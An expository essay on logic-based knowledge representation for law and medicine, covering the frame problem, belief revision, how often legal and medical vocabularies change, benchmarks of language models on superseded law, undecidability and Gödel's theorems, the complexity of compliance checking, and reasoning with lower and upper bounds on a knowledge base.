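If a tenant pays a fine, she no longer owes it, but she is still a tenant and her lease still ends in June. People take this for granted, but in ordinary logic, "she had a lease" and "she paid a fine" don't determine whether she still has a lease. With 100 kinds of event and 100 kinds of fact, a programmer might need nearly 10,000 statements of the form "this event doesn't affect that fact". John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

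Raymond Reiter's solution, from 1991, is to write one successor state axiom for each kind of fact. For a locked door it looks roughly like this:

```
Locked after event a   ↔   a locks the door
                           ∨ (Locked before a ∧ a does not unlock the door)
```

A fact holds after an event if the event makes it true, or if it was already true and the event doesn't make it false. Paying a fine isn't in the axiom, so it doesn't change the door. The programmer now needs about 100 axioms, each listing only the relevant events.

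*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) extends this method to duties. In the paper's example, an employee who unlocks a door must lock it again and must notify a manager after locking it.

| Event | State of the door afterwards | Duty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The employee walks to the door | Locked | None |
| The employee unlocks it | Unlocked | Lock the door |
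| The employee locks it | Locked | Notify a manager |
| The employee notifies a manager | Locked | None |

Kalala and colleagues represent duties by giving each situation a set of acceptable alternatives. Something is a duty if it is true in all of them. For example, unlocking a door leaves only alternatives in which the door is locked, so locking it becomes a duty. An event unrelated to duties carries every alternative forward. One successor state axiom describes how the set changes, and from it they derive that a duty persists until an event fulfils it.

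This suits a duty to do something once, but not a duty to keep the door locked all night, because by their theorem the duty ends as soon as the door is locked. Under the theorem, a manager also can't waive the duty and a legislature can't repeal it, since an unfulfilled duty persists through every event. So the method handles events under fixed rules, but would need further axioms to handle changes to the rules.

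Successor state axioms also depend on the programmer listing every event that could change a fact. Under the British Nationality Act, for example, a child can become a citizen when the parents marry after the birth. If the programmer leaves marriage out of the citizenship axiom, the program will conclude, without indicating any uncertainty, that the child's status hasn't changed.

### When a new fact contradicts old ones

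Sometimes nothing has happened, but someone learns that the base was wrong. Suppose a council's records contain one fact and one rule, and then a clerk reports that the log has no entry for Ana:

```
Old fact:   Sent(ana)                    The council sent Ana a notice.
Old rule:   Sent(x)  →  Logged(x)        The council logs every notice it sends.
New fact:   ¬Logged(ana)                 The log has no notice to Ana.
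```

These statements can't all be true. Either the council never sent the notice or the log is incomplete. We can't determine from logic alone which to accept, but if Ana's deadline for an appeal runs from the notice, the choice determines whether she can still appeal.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of such choices in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had come to the subject from law, where they asked what a legislature removes from a code when it repeals a norm that other norms still imply. Let K be everything that a person accepts, including all its logical consequences, and let K\*p be the result of revising K to accept p. The result must also contain all its own consequences. The other basic postulates are:

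```
Success:       K*p contains p.
Inclusion:     K*p contains nothing that doesn't follow from K and p together.
Vacuity:       If K doesn't contain ¬p, K*p is everything that follows from K and p.
Consistency:   K*p is consistent, unless p contradicts itself.
Equivalence:   If p and q are logically equivalent, K*p and K*q are the same.
```

Under two further postulates, revising by "p and q" gives the same result as revising by p and then simply adding q, as long as q doesn't contradict the result of revising by p.

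In Ana's case, the success postulate requires the council to accept that the log has no entry, and the consistency postulate requires it to give up another belief. The postulates allow it to drop the rule about the log, the fact about the notice, or both. To choose, the council must rank its beliefs by how reluctant it is to give them up. It might trust a clerk's memory of posting the letter more than a log that staff fill in by hand, but another council could reasonably do the opposite.

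The success postulate is the easiest to doubt. It requires a person to accept the newest information every time, even if the clerk searched the wrong year of the log. Later theories let the person reject it.

Working with K also hides how the entries are divided, which matters in practice because people edit a list of entries rather than an infinite set of consequences. Suppose one encoder records "the council sent the notice" and "Ana is over 65" as two entries, and another joins them with "and" in a single entry. Both bases have the same consequences. But if the council finds that it never sent the notice, deleting the false entry leaves Ana's age in the first base and removes it from the second. How an encoder divides a statute into entries can therefore affect what remains after a later correction.

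### Revising and updating

In 1991, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished learning about a fixed world from learning that the world has changed. Suppose an official knows that a shop has exactly one of two permits, A or B, but not which one.

Suppose an official knows that a shop has either permit A or permit B, but not both. If the official finds permit A in the files, the shop doesn't have B. This is a revision, because the world stayed the same and the discovery ruled out one of the two possibilities. But if the office grants the shop permit A today, the official can't conclude anything about B, because the shop may already have had B and now have both. This is an update, which applies the change separately to each possibility and keeps all the results. The sentence "the shop has permit A" leads to different conclusions in the two cases, so a program needs a record of why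 someone entered it.

An amendment is normally an update, but a court's new reading of an old statute is harder to classify. In *Bostock*, the majority argued that it was applying the ordinary meaning the words had in 1964. If so, the earlier appeals courts had been wrong, and an encoder should revise the rule back to its enactment. Justice Alito's dissent called the decision legislation. If he was right, the rule changed in 2020, and a conclusion from 1990 was correct for its date.

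American courts generally apply such a ruling to earlier events in cases that are still open, but they don't reopen every case that already has a final judgment. Neither start date fully matches this practice, so an encoder who wants to reproduce it has to record those judgments as well as the rule.

### How often vocabularies and laws change

SNOMED CT is a vocabulary of medical concepts used in more than 80 countries. Its January 2019 release added 11,903 concepts and deactivated 3,035, according to *Identification of missing concepts in biomedical terminologies using sequence-based formal concept analysis*. It already had over 300,000 concepts, so this was a change of a few per cent in six months. MeSH, which librarians use to index medical papers, changes more slowly. *MeSH Concept Relevance and Knowledge Evolution* (2024) found changes to about 1% of its headings per release.

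New medical discoveries explain only some of the changes to SNOMED CT. Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026), in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*, list the reasons its editors had recorded for withdrawing concepts by December 2025. The counts total 143,809. Only 9,041 concepts were labelled "outdated", while 38,888 duplicated other concepts and 32,800 were ambiguous. Some of the other labels are administrative and may hide real changes in medicine, but many of the withdrawals were evidently repairs to the vocabulary.

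Repairs can still change the answer to a medical question. If researchers ask for every patient with any subtype of a disease, the result depends on which concepts the editors have placed under that disease. *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation* reports that, according to members of a research network, changes to SNOMED CT's hierarchy had altered the sets of concepts their studies use. A withdrawn concept may also have no replacement. In July 2026 the editors withdrew eleven concepts for patients awaiting a procedure. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) lists no replacement for them, so software can't automatically convert old records that use them.

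One edit near the top of a hierarchy can affect thousands of concepts below it, so the number of changed entries doesn't show how many conclusions changed. *The Logical Difference for the Lightweight Description Logic EL* (2014) therefore compared the logical consequences of two 2009 versions of SNOMED CT. It tested 159 sets of terms, based on subsets used in British healthcare, and found different consequences for some of them.

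*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) reports that 50.7% of 156,650 decisions from four Thai courts or groups of courts cite at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016. Of the 1,031 Acts that Thailand's parliament has passed since 2002, 55% amended or repealed earlier ones.

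These figures overstate how often an old conclusion would now be wrong. A decision counts as affected if a single provision it cites has changed, even if only the wording is new. For example, an amendment to a section on dividing property after a divorce replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" but kept the equal split. But a small edit can also matter a great deal. In the Bankruptcy Act, a protection for buyers in good faith used to apply to "the two preceding sections" and now applies only to section 115, so buyers whose transfers a court cancels under section 114 have lost that protection.

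### Testing language models on superseded law

Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested how reading the wrong version of a law affects a model's answers. They gave 13 open-weight models questions from real cases, along with the sections that the court had relied on, in either the historical or the current text. In a 2014 case, a woman wanted her dead sister's social security payment, and the court refused because the law didn't list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model given the current text gets the case wrong.

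On a ten-point scale based on Thai bar exams, using the current text lowered the models' scores by an average of 0.45 points when an amendment had changed the relevant rule, but did not lower them when it had changed only the wording. The models still cited nearly the same section numbers, so someone who checked only the citations would hardly have noticed the difference. A warning for every amended section would also produce many false alarms, because 331 of the test's 759 questions about amended law involved only new wording.

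Choosing the right version of the law without help is harder. Huang and colleagues gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases from 2022 to 2024 and asked which provisions applied. All nine scored above 70% when the new Civil Code governed the case and below 25% when older law did. Most errors came from applying the Code to cases governed by older law, and a model that always chose the Code would show the same pattern.

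The models seem to have had most of the knowledge they needed. Given the text of a provision, they identified whether it came from the Code or an older statute with 88% to 100% accuracy. They also correctly answered more than 80% of a short set of questions about when the Code applies to earlier events. A hint to consider the timing of events and retroactivity raised GPT-5.4's score on older law from 24% to 42% at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from about 2% to 10%. Perhaps the models default to current law and don't check whether it applies unless prompted.

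Checking whether a given version of a law is in force is also easier than recalling which version is. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked eight models which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date, and the best score was about 61%. When the question named a version and asked whether it was in force, the best score was 93%, though guessing would score about 50%.

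Looking up the law by date works much better than relying on memory. Prior and colleagues wrote 113 questions that each depended on an older version of one German provision. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome on 35% from memory, 64% with web search, and 81% when a program first removed every version that wasn't in force on the date in the question. The score from memory is probably too low, because the model was told to use only the legal texts provided, and there were none, and it refused to answer 25 times. With web search, the models did worse on older cases than on recent ones, probably because search engines favour current law.

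Newer models can recall more old law. In the Thai study, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 with no legal texts, close to its 7.78 with a tool that searched the law in force at the time. But the prompt gave the model the date of the court's decision, and Prior and colleagues' questions also contained a date that a simple program could extract. A real dispute may contain a dozen dates, such as when the parties signed a contract, when one of them broke it, and when the other sued. A date filter given the wrong date will return the wrong law. Even the date of the decision isn't always the right one, since some of the Thai courts correctly applied laws that were no longer in force when they ruled.

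## What can be checked once the rules are exact

Even when every term is settled, the dates are right, and a domain's facts and rules are written down exactly, a program still has to work out what follows from them. Alglave and Cousot warn that precise rules may have consequences that take a lot of computation to derive or are undecidable, meaning that no procedure always stops with the right yes or no.

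Given a short list of rules about a fixed, finite set of claims, a program can apply every rule to the facts, add the new conclusions, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. The process must end because there are only finitely many claims to add. The program can then look up any claim and its negation and report which of the four statuses the claim has.

Even with exact rules, whether a program reaches an answer can depend on how it searches. Suppose a Prolog program has the rule "X is related to Y if Y is related to X", and someone asks it whether Ana is related to Ben. It may check whether Ben is related to Ana, then whether Ana is related to Ben, and repeat these two checks forever. A program that worked forwards from the facts would answer the question.

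For some rule systems, however, no search method works in every case. This can happen when the rules can keep producing new claims, for example about larger and larger numbers.

### A program written as rules

Here is a small computer program with two counters, a and b, which hold natural numbers:

```
1: If a is 0, go to line 4. Otherwise subtract 1 from a and go to line 2.
2: Add 1 to b and go to line 3.
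3: Add 1 to b and go to line 1.
4: Halt.
```

If a starts at 2 and b at 0, the program halts with b at 4. Let At(line, a, b) be the claim that the program reaches that line with those values in its counters. These rules then describe what the program does:

```
At(1, 0, b)      →  At(4, 0, b)
At(1, a + 1, b)  →  At(2, a, b)
At(2, a, b)      →  At(3, a, b + 1)
At(3, a, b)      →  At(1, a, b + 1)
At(4, a, b)      →  Halted
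```

The rules derive At(2, 1, 0) from the fact At(1, 2, 0), then At(3, 1, 1), then At(1, 1, 2), and so on until they reach At(4, 0, 4) and Halted. Each use of a rule corresponds to one step of the program, so if the program halts, its steps form a derivation of Halted. The rules derive only states that the program reaches, so they can't derive Halted if it runs forever.

Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that programs with just two counters can simulate any computer program, given a suitable encoding of the input. So if a procedure could always determine whether a rule system derives a claim, it could also determine whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

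His argument starts by assuming that a program H always predicts correctly whether another program would halt. Someone could then write a program D that reads a program's text, uses H to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D reads its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

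### Finding a derivation and ruling one out

Every derivation is a finite text, so a program can find a derivation of any derivable claim by going through all possible derivations, starting with the shortest. If the claim isn't derivable, the search may never end. Failing to find a derivation after a billion steps doesn't show that none exists, because the next step might find one.

Suppose line 2 of the example added 1 to a instead of b. The counter a would then be back at 2 whenever the program returned to line 1, while b kept growing. A search for Halted would never end, but a person can see that the program never halts, because a is never 0 at line 1. Undecidability rules out a single procedure that gets the answer right for all programs, but it still allows proofs like this about particular ones.

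This affects the four statuses unequally. A search can confirm the status "both" by finding one derivation of the claim and another of its negation. Confirming "claim only" also requires showing that the negation can't be derived, and confirming "neither" requires showing that neither the claim nor its negation can be. A program may therefore derive a claim without ever determining whether its status is "claim only" or "both". Negation as failure has the same weakness, since Prolog must finish searching for an exception before it can conclude that the exception doesn't apply.

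### Gödel's theorem and its assumptions

Logicians use "complete" in two ways, as Ernest Davis explains in *Logic*, a chapter of a textbook on commonsense knowledge. A logic is complete if everything that follows from a set of axioms can be proved from them, and Kurt Gödel proved that standard first-order logic is complete in this sense. A set of axioms is complete if every sentence of the language can be proved or disproved from it, which is the sense that applies in Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931.

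The halting problem leads to a version of this theorem. Bastounis and colleagues use an established result that turns "this program halts on this input" into "this polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers", with only nine unknowns. Suppose a knowledge base could derive every true statement of arithmetic and no false ones. To find out whether a program halts, one could search at once for a derivation that its equation has a solution and for a derivation that it has none. One of these searches would have to succeed, which would solve the halting problem, so no such base can exist.

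This argument assumes that the base derives only truths. Gödel's theorem, as J. B. Rosser improved it in 1936, rests on a weaker assumption. It applies to any consistent formalised system that contains elementary arithmetic, as Raatikainen explains in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*.

In a formalised system, a program must be able to determine whether any given statement is an axiom, and the rules must be equally mechanical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. Without this condition, one could take every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom. The resulting knowledge base would settle every question in arithmetic, but no program could list its axioms.

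Alglave and Cousot's definition allows such a base because it permits infinitely many rules and doesn't require a program to recognise them. So an exact base that settles every question of arithmetic exists as a mathematical object, though nobody could ever write it down. This fits their description of the universal knowledge base as a standard that no running system has to contain.

A consistent system of this type also can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The proof behind con-leche, one of Lean's verified kernels, therefore had to assume that set theory is consistent.

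### Claims about the base's own claims

A passport official may need to know whether an applicant made a false statement on the form. A knowledge base that covers this question must contain claims about whether other claims are true. The obvious rules are that "Ana was born in Leeds" implies "'Ana was born in Leeds' is true", and vice versa.

Suppose every other answer on Ana's form is true, and in the box for further information she has written "This form contains a false statement." If that sentence is true, something on the form is false, and it can only be the sentence itself. If it is false, the form contains a false statement, so the sentence is true. Both possibilities lead to a contradiction.

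If Ana had also lied about her birthplace, the same sentence would be true. Davis gives the example "Either this sentence is false or Paris is the capital of France", which is true but becomes a paradox if "Rome" replaces "Paris". An encoder therefore can't identify paradoxes from their wording alone, and banning every sentence that might be paradoxical would also exclude many harmless ones.

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that this problem has no complete solution within ordinary logic. If a language can describe its own sentences, as any language with basic arithmetic can, then no formula in it picks out exactly the true ones. *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (Tarski, 1944) discusses the usual remedy, which is to define truth for one language in another, called the metalanguage. In Ana's case, "false" would then apply only to the ordinary answers on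 the form. Her sentence would not refer to itself, and it would be false because those answers are all true.

A passport office would need only two or three such levels. But a knowledge base meant to cover every claim, including claims about the truth of its own claims, would need another level above every level, and no single level would cover everything.

Another solution is to drop the principle that every claim is either true or false, as Alglave and Cousot's closure already does. Every rule that could settle Ana's sentence requires the truth or falsity of that sentence as a premise, and no fact supplies it, so the sentence gets the status "neither". Without the principle, however, the closure can't reason by cases, so it could not derive Dana's accident cover from the shared rules alone.

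Claims about what the base derives are less troublesome than claims about what is true. A derivation is a finite text that a program can check, so a base with enough arithmetic can define "this base derives c". It can then express a sentence that amounts to "This base does not derive this sentence." If the base derives only truths, it can't derive that sentence, because the sentence would then be false. The sentence is therefore true but underivable. This isn't a contradiction because, as Davis explains, the reasoning that shows the sentence to be true takes place outside the base.

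Davis thinks that an AI program could run for a long time without meeting a harmful self-referential sentence, but he still compares a logic vulnerable to such sentences to a loaded grenade. He notes that self-referential sentences also appear in ordinary writing, such as a magazine article about pasta in which he found one.

### Law and ethics

Gödel's theorem doesn't show that law or ethics can't be fully known, although people sometimes take it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls many of the theorem's applications in other fields of philosophy controversial. The theorem is about formal systems, and a statute written in English isn't one. If someone encodes the statute as a finite list of rules about a finite number of people and dates, a program can compute everything that follows from those rules, and the theorem still doesn't apply.

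Even if the base includes arithmetic, the theorem guarantees only that the base leaves some statement about numbers unsettled. It doesn't show that any question about Dana's employment or the war memorial is unsettled. Lawyers had hard cases like these long before the theorem was published in 1931. A statement that can't be derived in this base may still be knowable, because a stronger base may derive it and people may have good reasons to accept it.

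Gödel's theorem also doesn't apply to much of the arithmetic in legal rules, because that arithmetic is too simple. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger gave a procedure for determining whether any statement about natural numbers is true, as long as it uses addition and doesn't multiply unknowns together. Tax and benefit rules mostly add amounts, apply fixed rates and compare the results with thresholds, and similar procedures can handle all of these operations. The solver that worked out whether a senior could afford the park relied on this type of arithmetic.

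### A definition that may refer to nothing

Bastounis and colleagues claim that "semantically faithful AI autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem". Their example is a textbook remark about r = 1/(n + 1), where n is the least natural number for which a certain equation has no solution. They argue that a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark into Lean if no such n exists.

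If the equation comes from a list of all polynomials with at least ten variables, one of which is n, then asking whether n exists can amount to asking whether a program runs forever on at least one input. This is because these polynomials can simulate computer programs.

A device that always answered the halting question correctly could be asked about input 0, then input 1, then input 2, and so on. If the program runs forever on some input, this search will find it, but if the program halts on every input, the search will never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no method of using the device works for every polynomial, so the question is harder than the halting problem. They get still harder questions by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n, with no upper limit in the hierarchy logicians use to rank such problems.

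The examples are very contrived. The textbook's author must pick an equation from an infinite list, define a number without showing that it exists, and then use it in an identity that holds for every number. A referee would just ask for a proof that the number exists. The wording isn't really ambiguous either, since the only doubt is whether any number fits the definition.

Someone who translated the textbook into French wouldn't need to settle that doubt. A translation into Lean could keep it too, by making the author's assumption explicit:

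```
If n is the least number for which the equation has no solution,
and r = 1/(n + 1), then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.
```

This version shows exactly what the author took for granted, which is better than Lean's silent default of 0, though Bastounis and colleagues might reply that the author asserted the identity without any condition. Their theorem also covers only translators that must always either translate or declare translation impossible. They accept that a real translator would sometimes have to output "I don't know".

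Legal texts contain such definitions, but usually about finite records. "The first year in which the company made no payment" identifies a year only if there was one without a payment, which a clerk can check in the accounts.

### One case and every possible case

A procedure that always ends may still take too long, but the closure of a finite set of rules can be computed quickly for one set of facts. A program can count the premises each rule still lacks. When it derives a claim, it lowers the count for every rule that has that claim as a premise, and when a count reaches zero, it adds the rule's conclusion. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the total length of the rules.

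Rules with variables take more work to check. In a town of 1,000 people, a rule about any two of them stands for a million rules about specific people, and a rule about any five stands for 10¹⁵. Programs avoid most of this work by considering only combinations that appear in the records, such as actual parents and children.

Questions about the rules themselves can take much more computation to answer, because the answer has to hold for every possible set of facts. For example, Alglave and Cousot's stability test determines whether merging claims adds new kinds of conclusion. For each rule, the test replaces the premises with every combination of claims merged with them and computes a closure each time. If there are |R| rules with at most a premises each, and no group of merged claims has more than k members, the test needs at most |R|·kᵃ closures.

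The table shows this limit for 1,000 rules and groups of three, with the time it would take at 1,000 closures a second.

| Premises per rule | Closures needed, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,000 | 9 seconds |
| 4 | 81,000 | 81 seconds |
| 10 | 59,049,000 | about 16 hours |
| 20 | about 3.5 trillion | about 110 years |

Legal rules can easily have ten premises if the encoder writes each exception as a separate premise. But the limit is for the case where every rule has ten premises and every premise belongs to a group of three. If one rule had ten premises and the other 999 had two, the test would need at most 68,040 closures, which would take just over a minute. A program can also stop as soon as one rule fails.

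An encoder may care about only a few questions, such as whether a passport application is ready, and want to know whether two claims can be merged without ever changing the answers. If every rule has at most one premise, this is easy to check. A program computes what follows from each claim alone and from its negation, and compares the results. With two premises, facts can work together:

```
scanned ∧ signed  →  ready
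```

Suppose no rule uses the claim "uploaded". It then differs from "scanned" only when "signed" is also among the facts, because "scanned" and "signed" together make the application ready. Testing each claim by itself would miss this difference. In a base with 30 other claims, there are more than a billion sets of facts in which such a difference could appear.

Alglave and Cousot prove that this question is coNP-complete, even if the rules never lead back to their own premises and only one claim's status matters. For a coNP question, a "no" always has a short proof, which here is one set of facts where the merge changes an answer. Finding that proof can be very hard, and a "yes" may have no short proof. "Complete" means that a fast method for this question would give a fast method for every question in coNP, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists.

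### Checking a company's procedures

Companies face a similar problem when they check whether their procedures comply with the law. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, represent a procedure as a network of tasks. Some tasks follow one another, some run in parallel, and at some points staff choose between alternatives. They label each task with the facts it makes true or false.

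A legal duty in this model has a requirement and may have a trigger and a deadline. For example, a bank may have to check a customer's identity at some point before it opens an account, or keep a customer's data encrypted for as long as it holds the data. The bank could ask whether *every* path through its procedure complies with its duties, or whether *at least one* path does. The table shows how hard these questions are. A "simple" duty contains only single facts, such as "identity checked", while a "compound" duty may combine them with "and", "or" and "not".

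| Legal duties | Does every path comply? | Does at least one path comply? |
|---|---|---|
| One simple duty, always in force | Fast | Fast |
| One simple duty with a trigger and deadline | Fast | Unknown when they wrote |
| Several simple duties | Fast | NP-complete |
| One or more compound duties | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

Problems in NP have short proofs for "yes" answers, while problems in coNP have them for "no" answers. For example, one path that complies with all the duties is enough to prove a "yes", but finding that path can be very hard.

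Earlier work by Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Pierre Kelsen had shown that the general problem is hard. The 2021 result is that a single compound duty is enough to make it hard, even if the duty is always in force. The proof turns a logical formula into a procedure with one choice for each symbol, which makes that symbol true or false. A formula with 30 symbols therefore gives a procedure with over a billion paths. The only duty is to keep the formula true throughout. Every path complies exactly when the formula is true for all values of its symbols, and checking that is a well-known coNP-complete problem.

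Simple duties are easier to check because a program can divide the procedure into nested parts. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) describes a method that looks for a way to violate each duty. It examines individual tasks, then combines the results for larger and larger parts of the procedure. With a compound duty, the program may have to record which combination of earlier choices led to each point.

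Checking that every path complies can be easier than finding a single path that does. All paths comply with all the duties exactly when all paths comply with each duty, so the bank can check the duties one at a time. To find one compliant path, it has to satisfy all the duties together, and a choice that helps with one duty may break another.

These results apply to procedures without loops. If staff can send a form back for correction any number of times, the procedure has infinitely many paths. The question can still be decidable if tasks only switch a fixed list of facts on and off, because the procedure will eventually return to an earlier state, but the number of possible states can be enormous.

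### Expressive power and cost

Statements in a more expressive language usually take more computation to check. Researchers have worked this out in detail for description logics, a family of languages for defining concepts in terms of one another. In 1984 Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque compared two such languages. In the first, a fast method could determine whether any concept was a special case of another. The second had one additional construction, which looked harmless but made the same problem as hard as any in coNP.

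The table compares some languages by the worst-case cost of determining whether a conclusion follows.

| Language | Something it can express | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finite rules without variables | If the picture and form pass their checks, the draft is ready | Roughly proportional to the length of the rules |
| EL, a small description logic | Viral pneumonia is pneumonia caused by some virus | Polynomial |
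| Propositional logic | At least one of three exceptions applies | coNP-complete |
| ALC, which adds "or", "not" and "only" to EL | A person whose children are all either citizens or settled | Exponential |
| SROIQ, the basis of the web language OWL 2 | A person with at least three children; a parent's brother is an uncle | More than exponential |
| First-order logic | All of these, with few restrictions | Undecidable |

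If a check takes polynomial time, doubling the size of the base might make it four or eight times slower, but if it takes exponential time, adding a single claim might double the time. The editors of SNOMED CT, the medical vocabulary, use a language close to EL, so a program can arrange its more than 300,000 concepts into a hierarchy in well under a minute. But EL has no "not", so an editor can't use it to define a disease by the absence of a symptom. The editor has to leave the absence out of the formal definition or treat it as a concept of its own.

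This trade-off is especially awkward for a universal knowledge base. Someone who builds a base for one purpose can choose the smallest language that covers it. A base that has to judge every claim in a domain must be able to express all of them, so a few difficult claims may require using a language that takes more computation for everything. The builders can reduce this computation by keeping most of the rules in a simpler language and using the more demanding one only where a question needs it. Cyc's specialised reasoners served much the same purpose.

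Another option is to limit how much computation a program can do instead of what its language can express. Users of the Ethereum network write contracts as computer programs, which could in principle run forever. Ethereum charges a fee for each step and stops a run when the payment runs out, so it can run a contract without first determining whether the contract would halt. But if the payment runs out before the contract finishes, the run has no effect beyond using up the fee, even if it would have finished one step later.

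### Hard in the worst case

A coNP-complete problem has no known method that is fast on every instance, but the instances that arise in practice may be much easier. Solvers for propositional logic routinely handle problems with hundreds of thousands of variables. Trying every combination would take far too long, so when a set of choices leads to a contradiction, a solver identifies the few that caused it and never tries them together again.

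This works well when each rule depends on only a few choices, as is probably common in law and business. A bank's procedure with 30 yes-or-no choices could have over a billion paths. But if a duty to check identity depends on only three of those choices, a program needs to consider just eight combinations for that duty. The procedure in the hardness proof is hard to check because its single duty can depend on all the choices at once, which is rare in real regulations.

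However, solvers fail on some ordinary-looking rules. Suppose an office must assign 21 hearings to 20 judges on the same day, with no judge taking more than one. A person sees at once that this is impossible, and a solver that can count can also show this easily. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning most solvers use needs exponentially many steps to reach this conclusion if the rules mention each hearing and judge separately.

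Solvers that succeed in one field may not cope with a large base of mixed knowledge written in a very expressive language. In Cyc, for example, some queries timed out in the general theorem prover, and presumably somebody wanted them answered. The only reliable way to find out whether a solver will cope is to run it on the real rules and questions. If it times out, the program should report "unknown", since it might have found a derivation a minute later.

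Checking a derivation usually takes far less work than finding it. Lean takes advantage of this by using a kernel that only checks proofs. A lawyer or an AI model could likewise supply the chain of rules behind a legal conclusion, and a small program could confirm that every step follows. There may be no such chain for a claim that something is *not* derivable. Proving it sometimes requires a separate argument, such as showing that the counter a never reaches 0.

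A bank can also check each application as staff deal with it, which avoids the hard question about all possible paths. Working out whether a formula is true for one customer takes almost no time, however many symbols the formula contains. But a check during the process finds a problem only when it is about to happen. If the bank discovers at the last step that it isn't allowed to open the account, it may already have missed a deadline for telling the customer. A check of the whole procedure could have revealed that problem before anyone applied.

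## Drawing conclusions when the exact knowledge base is not available

A park warden can stop a car without having a complete definition of "vehicle". Alglave and Cousot prove a theorem that provides a method for reasoning with incomplete knowledge of this kind. When nobody can write down the exact knowledge base for a domain, or compute what follows from it, someone may still be able to write a lower base, whose consequences all follow from the exact base, and an upper base, whose consequences include all those of the exact base. Comparing the two can sometimes establish a claim's status in the exact base.

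### What two bounds can settle

One base is below another if the other's closure contains its own. The comparison ignores how each base reaches its conclusions, so the two can use completely different rules. Let K be any base between the lower one and the upper one. If the lower base derives a claim c and the upper base doesn't derive its negation, c has the status "claim only" in K:

```
K's closure contains the lower closure, which contains c, so K derives c.
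The upper closure contains K's closure but not ¬c, so K doesn't derive ¬c.
```

The other statuses have similar tests:

| Status of c in every base between the bounds | Test |
|---|---|
| Claim only | The lower base derives c, and the upper base doesn't derive ¬c |
| Negation only | The lower base derives ¬c, and the upper base doesn't derive c |
| Both | The lower base derives both c and ¬c |
| Neither | The upper base derives neither c nor ¬c |

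No better tests are possible with the same two bounds, because the lower and upper bases belong to the range. For example, if the lower base doesn't derive c, at least one base in the range doesn't have the status "claim only". A claim that fails all four tests is unresolved. This differs from "neither", which is a definite finding about the exact base.

Suppose the lower closure for "vehicle" contains only "a car is a vehicle" and "a pram is not a vehicle". The upper closure contains these claims plus "a bicycle is a vehicle" and "a bicycle is not a vehicle", since people have argued both sides of the bicycle question.

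| Is it a vehicle? | Lower base derives | Upper base derives | Status in the exact base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Yes | Yes | Claim only |
| Pram | No | No | Negation only |
| Bicycle | Nothing | Yes and no | Unresolved |

The bounds don't rule out any of the four statuses for the bicycle. This exaggerates the uncertainty, because any single definition of "vehicle" either covers bicycles or doesn't.

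The bounds can lose agreed conclusions for the same reason. In the dispute over whether Dana, the ride-hailing driver, is an employee, an encoder might use the shared rules as the lower base and everyone's pooled rules as the upper one. Both sides accept that Dana has accident cover, but the bounds leave it unresolved because it doesn't follow from the shared rules alone. The encoder can fix this by working out each side's closure separately and adding whatever appears in both to the lower base. This is the idea behind supervaluation.

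Bounds can also stop working when someone adds a fact. Suppose the lower base has a rule that anything with a motor is a vehicle, while the upper base lists only cars and bicycles as vehicles. If cars are the only motorised things on record, the lower base derives nothing that the upper one doesn't. But if someone adds a motorised scooter, the lower base classifies it as a vehicle and the upper base doesn't, so no base can lie between them. An encoder can prevent this by copying every fact and rule of the lower base into the upper one, so that the upper base derives everything the lower one does. This doesn't guarantee that the exact base still lies between them.

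An upper base can avoid some of the undecidability discussed earlier, where a search may never rule out a derivation of the negation. If the upper base is finite and simple, a program can compute its whole closure and check whether it contains the negation. If it doesn't, the exact base can't derive the negation either.

Alglave and Cousot use the first test to decide whether a program may act. Their passport app could mark a draft as ready if "ready" follows from the lower base and "not ready" doesn't follow from the upper base. If the test fails, the app may refuse to go ahead, but it shouldn't tell the user that the draft has failed its checks, because nobody has established that.

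A base that derives nothing is always a correct lower bound, and a base that derives every claim and its negation is always a correct upper bound, but together they don't settle any claims. To settle more claims, an encoder has to bring the bounds closer together, which requires knowing more about what the exact base contains.

### Abstract interpretation and theory approximation

Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot developed abstract interpretation in the 1970s as a way to prove things about a program without running it on every input. An analyser works out a simplified description that covers everything the program can do, and possibly more. One simple version records only the smallest and largest value that each variable can have. Take this program:

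```
x = 1 or −1, depending on the input
y = 10 / x
```

The analyser records that x lies between −1 and 1. That range includes 0, so the analyser raises a false alarm, warning that the program might divide by zero although x is never 0. In return, if the analyser gives no warning, no input can cause an error of the types it checks for. In 2003 an analyser called Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, was free of such errors. Its developers had adapted it to that kind of program to eliminate the false alarms.

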